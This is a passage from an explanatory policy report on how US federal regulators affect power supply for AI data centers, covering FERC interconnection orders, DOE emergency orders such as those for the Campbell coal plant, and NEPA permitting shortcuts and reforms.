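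Another provision of the Act bars FERC from ordering anyone to transmit power directly to a final consumer. This helps explain why the June orders mostly concern "eligible customers" that take transmission service on behalf of a large load. The eligible customer is usually the local utility, and if it does not want to serve the data center, the developer normally has to seek a remedy from the state.

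FERC's reach also has geographical limits. Most of Texas has its own grid with few links to the rest of the country, and FERC does not regulate its rates or connection rules. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene is on that grid. Much of the Southeast and West has no regional operator, so the June orders do not apply there either, although FERC regulates transmission by private utilities in those regions. The six regional operators cover nearly two-thirds of national electricity load, according to Wilson and Li.

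### How far the president can direct FERC

Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, passed in 1977, lets the Secretary of Energy propose a rule to FERC and set a reasonable deadline for a decision. FERC must consider the proposal and take final action, but it can reject it.

In January 2018, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected a proposal that Energy Secretary Rick Perry had made under section 403. Perry had proposed extra payments for power plants that kept 90 days of fuel on site, which would mainly have helped coal and nuclear plants. All five commissioners voted against it, including four whom President Trump had appointed.

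Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the same power on 23 October 2025. He asked FERC for standard federal rules for connecting new loads above 20 MW to the transmission system. Customers would pay the full cost of the network upgrades they required. Loads that agreed to let the operator reduce their supply when necessary would get faster treatment. The proposed study period was 60 days, according to *FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand* by Enchanted Rock, which sells on-site generators. Wright wanted a decision by 30 April 2026. FERC acted seven weeks after that date and issued orders to individual grid operators instead of the national rule he had proposed.

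The president can also pressure FERC through appointments and removals. He appoints its five commissioners, subject to Senate approval, and chooses the chair. No more than three commissioners may belong to one party, and the law lets him remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection has weakened in practice. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of other independent agencies with similar protections, and the Supreme Court let several of the dismissals take effect while the lawsuits continued. Willie Phillips, a Democratic commissioner, left FERC that April after the White House asked him to go.

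Even so, FERC has not simply followed the administration. In January 2026 the White House and a group of governors urged PJM to hold the emergency power purchase. In September FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). In October the Department of Energy filed comments with FERC, as any outside party would. It wanted PJM to track whether data center projects open, shrink or disappear, so that the customers responsible for new power plants would pay for them (Howland 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

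Even if FERC did everything the president wanted, it would still have to follow the Federal Power Act. It must show that an existing rule is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory before it imposes a new one, and a court can overturn the decision if the evidence is weak. A president can probably get a faster and more favorable vote, but he cannot give FERC control of retail service.

### Why a flexible data center can connect sooner

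Utilities build the grid for its busiest hours, so most of it has spare capacity the rest of the year. A customer that can cut its use of grid power during those hours may therefore be able to connect without waiting for an upgrade.

Suppose a region's lines and power plants can supply 10,000 MW. Demand exceeds 9,000 MW for only 40 hours a year, when it averages 9,300 MW and peaks at 9,600 MW. A developer wants to add a 1,000 MW campus that runs all the time.

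- With ordinary "firm" service, the region must be able to supply 10,600 MW at the peak. It is 600 MW short, so the campus waits for new lines or plants. Suppose that takes five years.
- With interruptible service, the campus connects now. It runs at full power for 8,720 hours a year and cuts back in the other 40 hours, by 300 MW on average and 600 MW at worst.

The campus opens five years sooner in exchange for giving up 12,000 megawatt-hours a year, or 0.14% of what it would otherwise use. That is equivalent to shutting down completely for 12 hours a year.

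Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American power systems could take about 76 GW of new load if the new customers accepted cuts averaging 0.25% of their annual use. The researchers compared regional demand with regional supply but did not check whether local lines could carry the power, so the estimate is best read as an upper limit.

The 40 hours also tend to cluster in heat waves or cold spells, so a company may have to cut back for several afternoons in a row. It can pause a training run and resume from a saved copy, but chatbot users expect immediate answers, so that work has to move to another site or run on batteries or generators. Spare grid capacity also shrinks as more data centers use it. If a second 1,000 MW campus connected in the example, both would have to cut back whenever other demand passed 8,000 MW, which could be hundreds of hours a year.

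Data centers' flexibility helps the grid only if the grid operator controls it. On 22 July 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data centers in PJM's region unexpectedly switched to their own generators after a routine grid disturbance. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) calls it the largest such transfer in PJM's history. A sudden drop in demand can disrupt voltage and frequency, as a sudden rise can. PJM has so far responded by asking FERC to approve rules that would keep data centers connected through minor disturbances.

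### What FERC has ordered so far

FERC's first major order, on 18 December 2025, concerned data centers built beside power plants in PJM. Developers like these sites because the plant already exists and the electricity doesn't have to travel far. FERC found that PJM's rules for them were unclear and unfair, and told it to offer three kinds of transmission service, which Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers* summarizes:

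- **Interim service.** The data center connects on an interruptible basis and gets firm service once the upgrades are finished.
- **Firm contract demand.** It buys a fixed amount of guaranteed grid supply and covers the rest itself. A 1,000 MW campus next to an 800 MW plant might buy only 200 MW.
- **Non-firm contract demand.** It uses a set amount of grid power when there is capacity to spare, with no guarantee.

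Under the old rules, a large data center that wanted full service would probably have had to wait until every necessary upgrade was complete, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. The order requires these campuses to help pay for second-by-second balancing of the grid and for the plants that restart it after a blackout, even when the campuses draw no power from the grid. FERC largely upheld its findings in June 2026 after several parties asked it to reconsider.

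The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, acted voluntarily and faster than PJM. In January 2026 FERC approved SPP's process for "high impact large loads", which is designed to complete studies in about 90 days. A companion process speeds up power plants built close to such a load. The plant can start running before it completes the ordinary connection process, as long as it never produces more than the forecast demand of the load it serves. In June FERC also approved a conditional service for large loads. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026) describes this sequence of approvals.

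On 18 June 2026 FERC tried to bring the other regions along. It issued six "show-cause" orders, which gave each regional operator 60 days to explain why its existing rules were fair or propose better ones. Each operator also had 30 days to report on how it would find enough generation for large loads. FERC described the reforms it had in mind:

- Special procedures for new loads of 50 MW or more, compared with the 20 MW threshold in the Energy Department's proposal.
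- Studies lasting 60 to 90 days, with applications accepted at any time.
- Financial commitments that rise as a project advances, including a minimum payment toward upgrades.
- Interruptible services for flexible loads and for those waiting for upgrades.
- Joint studies of a large load and a power plant near it.

The orders suggest reforms but do not change any operator's rules or prescribe new ones, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. SPP had the least to change because it had already adopted several of the reforms.

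Wilson and Li argue that separate orders are harder for states to challenge than a single national rule, because they apply only to operators that FERC already regulates. But separate orders take longer, because each region has to write its own proposal and FERC has to judge each one. Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*), but that would also require further proceedings.

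Consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order did not settle who pays for network upgrades, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. FERC wants operators to publish those costs and secure payments toward them, but states still decide how to divide costs among retail customers.

### Why FERC rejected PJM's plan

PJM had meanwhile developed its own response to the shortage of power plants. New data centers could either bring their own generating capacity or connect without it and accept being cut off first when supplies ran short. The second option resembles the interruptible service in the example above, and it would have let many campuses connect without waiting for new plants.

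FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October 2026. It said the curtailment rules intruded on state authority and might discriminate against some customers (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). According to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Hill, the commissioners wrote that the law leaves retail sales "to the states alone".

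This seems to differ from the interruptible service that FERC had told PJM to offer because the shortage is different. FERC can decide who uses a crowded line, since the line is part of the interstate grid. But choosing which retail customers go without power when the region has too few power plants looks much more like a state decision.

RTO Insider reported that FERC also denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, which wanted a queue that would make large loads wait until the region had enough generation and transmission for them. PJM therefore has no clear right to turn data centers away and no approved way to cut them off before other customers.

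States can act where federal powers fall short. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires new loads of 75 MW or more to disclose duplicate requests and lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. One law was enough because Texas controls nearly all of its grid. On the PJM grid, 13 states and the District of Columbia would have to make similar decisions.

### The November filings

The six operators answered the June orders between 13 and 19 November 2026, with several of the main filings arriving on the 16th, according to *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). The original deadline was in mid-August, though the orders let operators ask to pause the proceedings.

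PJM's proposal, which goes furthest, would study power plants and large loads together and cut the projected time for the interconnection process from two years to one. Developers would have to show sooner that they are ready to build, and would get early results to help them decide whether to continue. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) also mentions new transmission services for flexible loads. PJM wants a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027.

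One year is still at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days that FERC suggested. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026), John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members include large electricity users, predicts that a "mega queue" would slow both new power plants and new customers. He has an interest in the outcome, but his concern is reasonable because PJM has no load queue today. A data center with an easy connection could wait longer than it would today if it had to wait for the study of a complicated power plant.

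New England would start its new process on 1 June 2027. Interruptible loads there would have to cut back, fully or partly, when the electricity price passes $250 per megawatt-hour. A price trigger is simple and gives companies some warning, but it may force cutbacks more often than shortages occur. Gas is expensive during a long cold spell, and electricity prices can stay high for days even when there is enough power.

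### When something still has to be built

PJM acknowledges that the speed of studies is the part its planners can influence. How much a faster study helps depends on what the utility has to build afterward. The table assumes that the study and the data center's construction start together, that construction takes 24 months, and that grid work begins when the study ends.

| Grid work needed | Time after the study | Opening with a 24-month study | Opening with a 12-month study | Time saved |
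|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short link to a substation with spare capacity | 6 months | Month 30 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| New substation with a large transformer | 36 months | Month 60 | Month 48 | 12 months |
| New long-distance line | 120 months | Month 144 | Month 132 | 12 months |

At the easiest site, power is ready in month 18 but the building isn't finished until month 24, so the data center starts running only six months sooner, half of the year saved on power. At the hardest site, it starts a full year sooner, but that shortens the wait by only 8%.

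Interruptible service can save much more time. Suppose the third campus needs both a new substation and a new long-distance line, and the existing lines are full for only a few dozen hours a year. With a 12-month study, the campus could open in month 48, when the substation is ready, and run on interruptible power for the seven years until the line is finished in month 132. Interruptible service helps very little if the existing lines are full most of the time, and the campus still needs its substation before it can open.

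FERC also wants operators to consider equipment that increases the capacity of existing lines, such as wires that carry more current on the same towers. A utility can usually install this equipment much faster than it can get permission for a new route. A priority rating could also shorten the wait for a transformer, but another buyer would have to wait longer.

### Britain's reordered queue

Britain has gone further than the United States in clearing its queue. Projects there used to connect roughly in the order they applied, and by 2025 the queue held more than 700 GW, several times what the country expected to need in 2030. In April 2025 the energy regulator, Ofgem, approved a rule prioritizing projects that were both ready and needed.

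The National Energy System Operator, a public body, then asked developers for evidence such as land rights and planning progress. It also checked power plants and batteries against the government's plans for 2030 and 2035. In December 2025 it announced that 283 GW of generation and storage had passed. Projects that failed lost their place in the queue and any firm connection date, even if they had applied years earlier.

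The reform did less to control data centers because it tested large customers mainly for readiness, while power plants were tested for both readiness and need. Requests from large customers tripled from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. In early 2026 Ofgem counted about 140 proposed data centers requesting a total of about 50 GW, more than the country's peak demand that winter. It began consulting on tougher tests for them.

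An American version of the British reform would be hard to carry out. Britain has one system operator, one energy regulator and a Parliament that can change the terms of existing connection agreements. In the United States, FERC could approve stricter readiness tests region by region, but choosing which retail customers the country needs most would conflict with the same state authority that defeated PJM's plan. The British reform also could not build the missing power lines. More than half of the generation and storage that passed was for after 2030, partly because the grid would not be ready for it sooner.

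## Can emergency orders supply the electricity?

Emergency orders can keep an old power plant open or get a region through a heat wave, but a new data center could not safely depend on them for years. DOE issued 68 of these orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act between January and mid-November 2026. Some kept extra power plants available. Others let grid operators make data centers run their own generators, which leaves more grid power for everyone else. In September a federal appeals court ruled that DOE had exceeded its authority when it stopped a Michigan coal plant from closing. The plant is still open because DOE has issued a new order and asked for a rehearing.

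### What the law allows

Section 202(c) dates from 1935. DOE can use it during a war, or whenever the Secretary of Energy determines that an emergency exists. The emergency can result from a sudden increase in demand, from a shortage of electricity, power plants, transmission lines, fuel or water, or from "other causes".

The Secretary can then order "temporary connections of facilities" and any generation, delivery or transmission of electricity that he thinks will best meet the emergency. He can do this without a request, notice or a hearing. This makes section 202(c) one of the government's fastest powers over the grid. In 2026 DOE answered several grid operators' requests within a day.

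Some power plants cannot run at full output without breaking the pollution limits in their permits. Since 2015, an owner who breaks an environmental rule by obeying a section 202(c) order has not been liable for it. In return, Congress put limits on orders that conflict with environmental law:

- The order expires after 90 days at most. DOE can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, after consulting the responsible environmental agency.
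- The plant may run only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency.
- DOE must keep environmental damage as low as practicable.

The law does not cap the number of renewals. An order that raises no environmental conflict has no fixed expiry date, but it still depends on an emergency.

DOE does not pay for the electricity it orders. If the companies involved can't agree on who pays, FERC sets the terms. The cost usually ends up on customers' bills.

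### What DOE ordered in 2026

The table sorts the orders in the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), a public list, as it stood in mid-November.

| Purpose | Orders | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Keep plants open past their planned retirement | 21 | About 90 days |
| Let grid operators call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites | 17 | 1 to 8 days |
| Let generators exceed pollution or other permit limits | 15 | 1 to 15 days |
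| Run particular plants, with no permit waiver in DOE's summary | 7 | 2 to 90 days |
| Keep Puerto Rico's grid working | 8 | About 90 days |

The categories overlap a little. Nine of the 17 backup-generator orders also direct particular power plants to run, and some of the seven orders in the fourth row may waive permit limits in their full text.

Most of the orders on permit limits came during the winter storm of late January. One let PJM run every plant in its region at maximum output regardless of permits. Such an order adds power within hours, but only from plants whose output was limited by permits. If 20 plants could each produce another 25 MW, the region would gain 500 MW, but only until the storm passes.

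The 21 retention orders cover seven plants in six states. Early in 2026, when the orders covered six plants, Utility Dive reported that DOE had not let any of the orders lapse and put the plants' combined capacity at about 4,300 MW. That is more than three times what Amazon's New Carlisle campus can draw. The orders prevented a loss of capacity but added none, because the plants already existed.

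### Using data centers' backup generators

Large data centers keep generators or batteries in case the grid fails. An emergency order first allowed PJM to call on them in January 2026, and PJM requested another in May. Power plants often close for maintenance in spring, when demand is usually low. In mid-May, temperatures in parts of the region rose into the nineties Fahrenheit. PJM brought back the plants it could, but on 17 May it still expected to have less than 5,800 MW in reserve at the next day's peak.

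DOE approved PJM's request the next day. Under the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), the process was as follows:

1. PJM first uses nearly all its other tools, such as starting every available plant and calling on customers who have agreed to cut their demand.
2. If it is about to declare a level 3 energy emergency alert, the stage at which utilities may begin rolling blackouts, it can direct data centers and other large sites to run their backup generators.
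3. Each site uses its own electricity, which frees the same amount of grid power for other customers. A site with 50 MW of generators frees up to 50 MW.
4. PJM tells DOE within a day which generators it used.

The order exempted hospitals, military sites, emergency call centers, water plants and gas pipelines. It lasted three days, and the companies affected could seek to recover their costs through electricity rates.

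These orders can burden data centers. The operator has to burn fuel and wear out equipment it bought for its own protection, and it loses some of its safety margin when the grid is most likely to fail. In *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn expects developers to consider a region's power shortages more closely when they choose sites, and the risk of curtailment more closely when they negotiate contracts.

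For everyone else, the orders are a sensible last resort. DOE estimates that the country has tens of gigawatts of backup generation, and using some of it is better than cutting off homes in a heat wave. A planned switch to backup power is also much safer for the grid than the sudden one in PJM's region in July.

PJM received nine of the 17 backup-generator orders. DOE issued the latest on 12 October, three days after FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off new data centers first in a shortage. The order gave PJM another way to reduce data centers' demand on the grid, but only for four days, and the data centers could keep running on their own power.

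The May order did not make it easier to connect new data centers. DOE specified that the backup generators "shall not be considered a capacity resource", so PJM cannot count them when it calculates whether it has enough supply. PJM may avoid a blackout by using them in an emergency, but it can't commit their power to future data centers.

### The Campbell coal plant

The retention orders began with the J.H. Campbell plant in western Michigan, which can produce about 1,400 MW. In 2021 its owner, Consumers Energy, announced that it would close the plant on 31 May 2025, 15 years before the end of its design life. Michigan's utility regulator and MISO, the grid operator for Michigan and 14 other states, approved the plan. They found that new and expanded power sources would more than replace the plant.

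On 23 May 2025, eight days before the planned closure, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered Campbell to stay available until 21 August. He cited high expected summer demand and too little "dispatchable" capacity, meaning plants that operators can turn on when needed. Dan Scripps, the chair of Michigan's utility commission, replied that there was no energy emergency in Michigan or the MISO region (Axios, *Michigan order signals next stage of Energy Department's coal support*, 2025).

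Power Magazine's *DOE Issues Rare Emergency Order to Delay Michigan Coal Plant Retirement* (2025) notes that DOE issued most of its recent emergency orders after hurricanes or extreme weather had already strained the grid. The Campbell order, by contrast, was meant to prevent a shortage that had not yet begun. In *The President and the Power Grid* (2026), Klass and Owen consider it a sharp break with previous administrations to use a law designed for wars and sudden emergencies to stop coal plants from retiring.

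Wright has renewed the order every 90 days, and his reasons have become broader. The first order relied partly on an assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards. NERC had found that the MISO region faced an elevated risk of shortages that summer. DOE later argued that the emergency would probably continue for years. By May 2026 the administration was linking the emergency to the power needs of new AI data centers and coal plant closures, according to WKAR (2026), a Michigan public broadcaster. The broader reasons made the orders more relevant to AI but harder to defend in court, because a shortage that lasts for years looks more like a planning problem than an emergency.

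### What the plant costs

Estimates of the cost vary widely. In May 2026, a lawyer for Consumers Energy put the net cost so far at $43 million, according to Inside Climate News, while Michigan and other opponents estimated much more. Earthjustice, which represented two of the groups that sued, cites the company's financial filings for a cost of more than $248 million by June, or $642,000 a day, in *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026). *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that by November the company said it had spent more than $300 million to keep the plant open.

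Part of the gap may arise because one figure is "net", which normally means it subtracts what the plant earns from selling electricity. A net figure would therefore be the better measure of the burden on customers. It is hard to tell how much of the gap this explains, and the companies and states are still arguing over costs at FERC.

Even the higher figure for Campbell, $642,000 a day, would be small for an AI company. It comes to about $234 million a year, while a gigawatt campus costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip. But Consumers Energy wants to recover the money from electricity customers across the Midwest, most of whom have no connection to a data center.

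### DOE's reliability argument

The best argument for the retention orders is that keeping a plant open is much easier than reopening it. A closed plant loses its workers and fuel contracts, and eventually its permits, so nobody can restart it in the middle of a cold spell. New gas turbines take years to arrive. If a shortage is likely within a few years, the government needs to act before the first blackout.

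NERC's long-term assessment found PJM at high risk of shortfalls over the next five years because data centers are increasing demand faster than companies are adding power plants. DOE has long recognized in its regulations that poor planning or a failure to build enough plants can lead to an emergency.

Campbell has been useful at times. DOE reports that the plant produced more than 650 MW every day during Winter Storm Fern, from 21 January to 1 February 2026 (statement reproduced in T&D World's *U.S. Secretary of Energy Renews Emergency Order to Address Critical Grid Reliability*). That is a little under half of its capacity. The plant ran during a dangerous period, but this does not show that it prevented blackouts, since other plants might have covered the gap.

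The best evidence against DOE is NERC's summer 2026 assessment. It lowered the risk for the MISO region from "elevated" to "normal" without counting Campbell and the other retained plants as available supply, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026). On this evidence, the MISO region did not need Campbell to get through an ordinary summer. DOE has a better case in regions such as PJM, and for the years around 2030, but that is mainly a reason for states and utilities to secure more capacity now.

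### What the court said "emergency" means

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order. On 11 September 2026, three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., unanimously struck it down. Under the ruling, *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), DOE must identify a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity. The risk must also be one that "calls for immediate action by DOE in particular, as opposed to by the states".

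The court relied on the statute's wording, structure and history. The two provisions just before section 202(c) offer milder ways to deal with shortages. Section 202(a) encourages utilities to coordinate voluntarily, and section 202(b) lets FERC order a connection or a sale of power when a state or utility asks for one. The judges concluded that Congress meant section 202(c) as a last resort. States have also controlled power plants for almost a century, and they decide which ones to build or close. The judges wrote that DOE's reading would let it choose its preferred power sources in any state and bypass the state's planning.

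The ruling should not affect most of the short orders. PJM's request in May concerned the next day's peak, and PJM had already tried other measures. A forecast that data centers will outgrow the power supply in 2030 is very different, because states and utilities have several years to respond.

The court accepted that DOE could still step in when states, utilities and grid operators are "unable or unwilling to respond". If a state refused to deal with a shortage that was about to cause blackouts, DOE could order a plant to stay open, even if years of data center growth had caused the shortage. But DOE would need much stronger evidence than it had for Campbell, where the state and the grid operator had approved a replacement.

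### DOE's response to the ruling

DOE issued a new retention order for a plant in Washington state on the day of the ruling. Within two weeks it had renewed the orders for two Indiana plants and one in Colorado. On 13 November it issued its seventh Campbell order, which runs until 12 February 2027.

Wright again argued that the plant was needed to prevent blackouts. DOE said it disagreed with the court and has asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A group of states led by West Virginia supports a rehearing, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. The court had not decided by 16 November, and the case could still go to the Supreme Court.

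*Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026) describes the November order as defiance of the court, but the legal position is a little less clear. The case concerned only the first order, which had expired more than a year before the ruling. Also, an appeals court's judgment normally does not take effect while a timely request for rehearing is pending. But if the November order rests on the same kind of long-term shortage as the first, it has the same legal weakness.

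In its latest orders for Campbell and the Colorado plant, DOE tells the grid operator to run the plant only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency. DOE's summaries of the previous orders mentioned only keeping costs low. This small change in wording may help DOE argue that it is respecting the statute's limits, but it does not address the court's main objection that there was no emergency.

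The case also shows how long DOE can use the power before a court stops it. Challengers must first ask DOE to reconsider an order, and in the two earliest Campbell cases DOE gave its full answer only after the order had expired. The court ruled almost 16 months after the first order. By then Campbell had stayed open more than a year past its retirement date, and each renewal had given the challengers another order to challenge.

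### Could an emergency order power a new campus?

If a 1,000 MW campus needed five years of supply until a new power plant was ready, DOE would have to issue 21 consecutive 90-day orders to keep an old plant running for it. The Campbell orders already cover 21 months, so a determined administration could probably keep renewing such orders for a while. But the campus would lose its supply if a court, a new president or a mechanical failure shut the old plant down. Few lenders would finance a project worth tens of billions of dollars with that risk.

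A retained plant also serves the whole region rather than one customer, so the developer would still need a grid connection, and the utility would still have to decide whether it had enough capacity. Retention orders can help indirectly by keeping more plants on the system. But a utility can't rely on these orders in a long-term plan, because the government might not renew them.

The short orders fit the problem better. If a region with a new campus would run short for only 40 hours a year, mostly during a few heat waves, DOE could cover those hours with a handful of short orders. But the utility would have to connect the campus without knowing whether DOE would help. Interruptible service gives the utility the same relief and doesn't depend on an emergency.

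DOE might also be able to order a utility to connect the campus itself. The statute allows the Secretary to order "temporary connections", without limiting the phrase to power plants, and the "delivery" of electricity. If the campus and an adjacent substation were finished and only a contract dispute kept the campus off the grid, an order could in theory get it power within days.

That order would be difficult to defend in court. Its purpose must be to meet the emergency, and adding 1,000 MW of demand during a shortage makes the shortage worse. The judges in the Campbell case described section 202(c) as a power to "briefly compel generation or interconnection", while a campus needs service for decades. Two earlier connection orders instead used existing equipment to bring electricity to people who needed it. After the blackout of August 2003, DOE ordered the use of an undersea cable between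 Connecticut and Long Island that a permit dispute had kept idle. After Hurricane Ike in 2008, DOE let a Houston utility connect to a neighboring system to restore power.

DOE would have a stronger case if the campus had its own gas turbines and could send power to the grid. DOE could then order a temporary connection so the turbines could supply the region during a shortage. The campus might also benefit from the connection, but it would have no right to keep it after the emergency. During a war, DOE would not need to prove an emergency, and a military AI site that had lost its power supply would be a much better candidate for an order than a new commercial campus. Even then, the order would work only if the lines and transformers were already in place.

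## How much time do environmental exemptions save?

Most AI data centers would gain nothing from an exemption from federal environmental review under NEPA, because they don't need that review. A campus on private land usually needs local approval and a state air permit, and neither triggers NEPA. An exemption can save more than a year for a campus on federal land, or for a pipeline or power line that serves one. But emergency exemptions now help less, because on 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a law that limits NEPA lawsuits against projects of all kinds. Air permits for on-site gas turbines are a more direct obstacle for a company that wants to build quickly. Around Memphis, xAI ran turbines before it had permits for them, and a federal court has not yet decided whether its Mississippi turbines were legal.

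### When NEPA applies

Federal leases and permits can trigger environmental review under NEPA, and so can federal funding if the agency has substantial control over the project. The agency must consider alternatives before it decides, but it may approve a harmful project if it has properly examined the harm.

Gas turbines on private land, power lines that avoid federal land and pipelines within one state usually don't need a NEPA review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), an interstate gas pipeline needs a certificate from FERC, a new reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a line across federal land needs permission from the agency that manages it. Each of these approvals normally requires a NEPA review.

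A single project can need both state and federal approval. The developers of Homer City in Pennsylvania plan to build 4.5 GW of gas turbines on the site of an old coal plant to power data centers. The turbines need state permits, but the new pipeline connection needs FERC's approval, so NEPA could delay the gas supply even though it doesn't apply to the turbines.

Two other rules let many campuses avoid a NEPA review. A 1974 law exempts Clean Air Act decisions, so an air permit for turbines does not trigger a review. The Army Corps of Engineers also issues general permits for minor damage to wetlands and streams, and it completes the NEPA review for those permits in advance. The general permit for commercial development now explicitly mentions data centers, but it covers losses of no more than half an acre. Developers can often rearrange a site to stay within that limit.

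### How long a review takes

NEPA has three levels of review:

| Level | When an agency uses it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The type of action normally has no significant effect | Days to months |
| Environmental assessment | The effects are uncertain or probably minor | A year or more |
| Environmental impact statement | Significant effects are likely | About two years |

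Impact statements completed in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years, 28% less than in 2020, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). Impact statements make up only about 1% of NEPA reviews. Recent national figures for the other two levels, assessments and exclusions, are scarcer. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office reported that assessments took an average of 13 months at DOE and about a year and a half at the Forest Service. Exclusions took a day or two at DOE and almost six months at the Forest Service.

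Supporters of faster permitting often cite a much longer average of 4.5 years. TechInformed attributes this figure to the Council on Environmental Quality, which calculated it from reviews completed between 2010 and 2018. A quarter of those reviews took more than six years, which pulled up the average. The 2.2-year median is a better guide for a project that starts now, although a controversial pipeline could easily take longer.

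Developers can also pay for a faster review, even without an emergency. Under the July 2025 budget law, a developer who pays 125% of the cost of a review should get an environmental assessment within 180 days or an environmental impact statement within a year. That fee is trivial for a company building a multibillion-dollar campus. An early draft of the law would also have blocked most lawsuits against these reviews, according to ENR's *Senate Committee Advances Budget With Fast-Tracked NEPA Option*, but Congress dropped that part.

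### The administration's shortcuts

President Trump's main order on data center permits, Executive Order 14318 of 23 July 2025, covers AI data centers that need more than 100 MW and the power plants, power lines and equipment that serve them. Nearly every frontier AI campus would qualify. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) lists four ways to do so: an investment of at least $500 million, more than 100 MW of new electrical load, importance to national security, or designation by a cabinet department.

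The order tells the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants and other support to these projects. Federal money can trigger a NEPA review, but the order presumes that funding below half of a project's cost does not. A $10 billion campus could therefore receive a $4.9 billion federal loan without a review. A court may reject that presumption, because under the statute NEPA's reach depends on how much control the agency has over the project, and an agency that lends $4.9 billion will probably want a good deal of control.

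The order also asks agencies to create new categorical exclusions. Several agencies, including DOE and the Interior Department, had already expanded their lists that summer. An exclusion can replace a year of work with a short form, but the agency must still check for extraordinary circumstances, such as a rare species on the site.

FAST-41, a program Congress created in 2015, coordinates the agencies working on a large project and publishes a timetable for their decisions. A project normally qualifies if it is subject to NEPA, will probably cost more than $200 million and has no other fast track. The July order also lets the program's director list data centers as "transparency projects." Listing makes delays visible and may embarrass a slow agency, but it doesn't waive a permit or help a campus that needs no federal approval.

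The Interior Department shortened reviews the most. In April 2025, citing the national energy emergency, it announced that it would finish environmental assessments in about 14 days and environmental impact statements in about 28. It approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. Like the emergency declaration, these timetables could help a gas pipeline for a data center campus but not the campus itself.

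### What courts accept

In May 2025 the Supreme Court made ordinary NEPA reviews much easier to defend. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had thrown out the approval because it found that the impact statement of more than 3,600 pages did not adequately cover the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed the decision without dissent.

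The justices told courts to defer to agencies on how much detail a review needs. They also said that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that a flawed review does not automatically justify canceling an approval. An agency that approves a pipeline to an AI campus can now argue that it doesn't have to study pollution from the campus's turbines, which it does not regulate. Federal guidance quoted by the National Law Review supports much the same position.

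Courts have been less consistent about whether an emergency lets an agency skip or shorten a review. During the Gulf War, the Air Force began night flights from a base in Massachusetts without the usual review, and in 1991 a federal court accepted that the war justified this. In 2008 the White House declared an emergency so that the Navy could train with sonar off California before finishing an impact statement. The lower courts rejected the emergency claim because the Navy had planned the exercises long in advance. The Supreme Court did not decide whether there had been an emergency. It let the training go ahead on the Navy's terms because it considered the military need more important than the likely harm to marine mammals.

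AI's electricity demand looks more like the Navy's exercises than the Gulf War, because utilities have forecast it for years. In May 2025, fifteen states challenged the energy emergency and the Army Corps' use of it, arguing that no real emergency existed. The appeals court that ruled on the Campbell coal plant also refused to treat a long-term shortage as an emergency, though it was interpreting a different law. A military AI project would have a better chance, since judges might let it continue even if they doubted the emergency.

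### What Congress changed in December 2026

The new law is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA. It passed the Senate 62 to 33 and the House 249 to 176. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes the main changes for lawsuits over NEPA reviews:

- Opponents have 150 days to sue, instead of up to six years.
- Only people who raised the issue during the public comment period, and who claim direct harm, can sue.
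- If a court finds a flaw, it can only send the review back to the agency, and the project can go ahead in the meantime.
- A court cannot temporarily halt a project because of a possible NEPA violation alone.

The shorter deadline may not change much, although it has attracted the most attention. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, Bookbinder (2026) strongly opposed the October version of the bill but considered 150 days more than enough for anyone who had followed the review. He objected much more to the limits on what courts can do, which he thought would make NEPA unenforceable.

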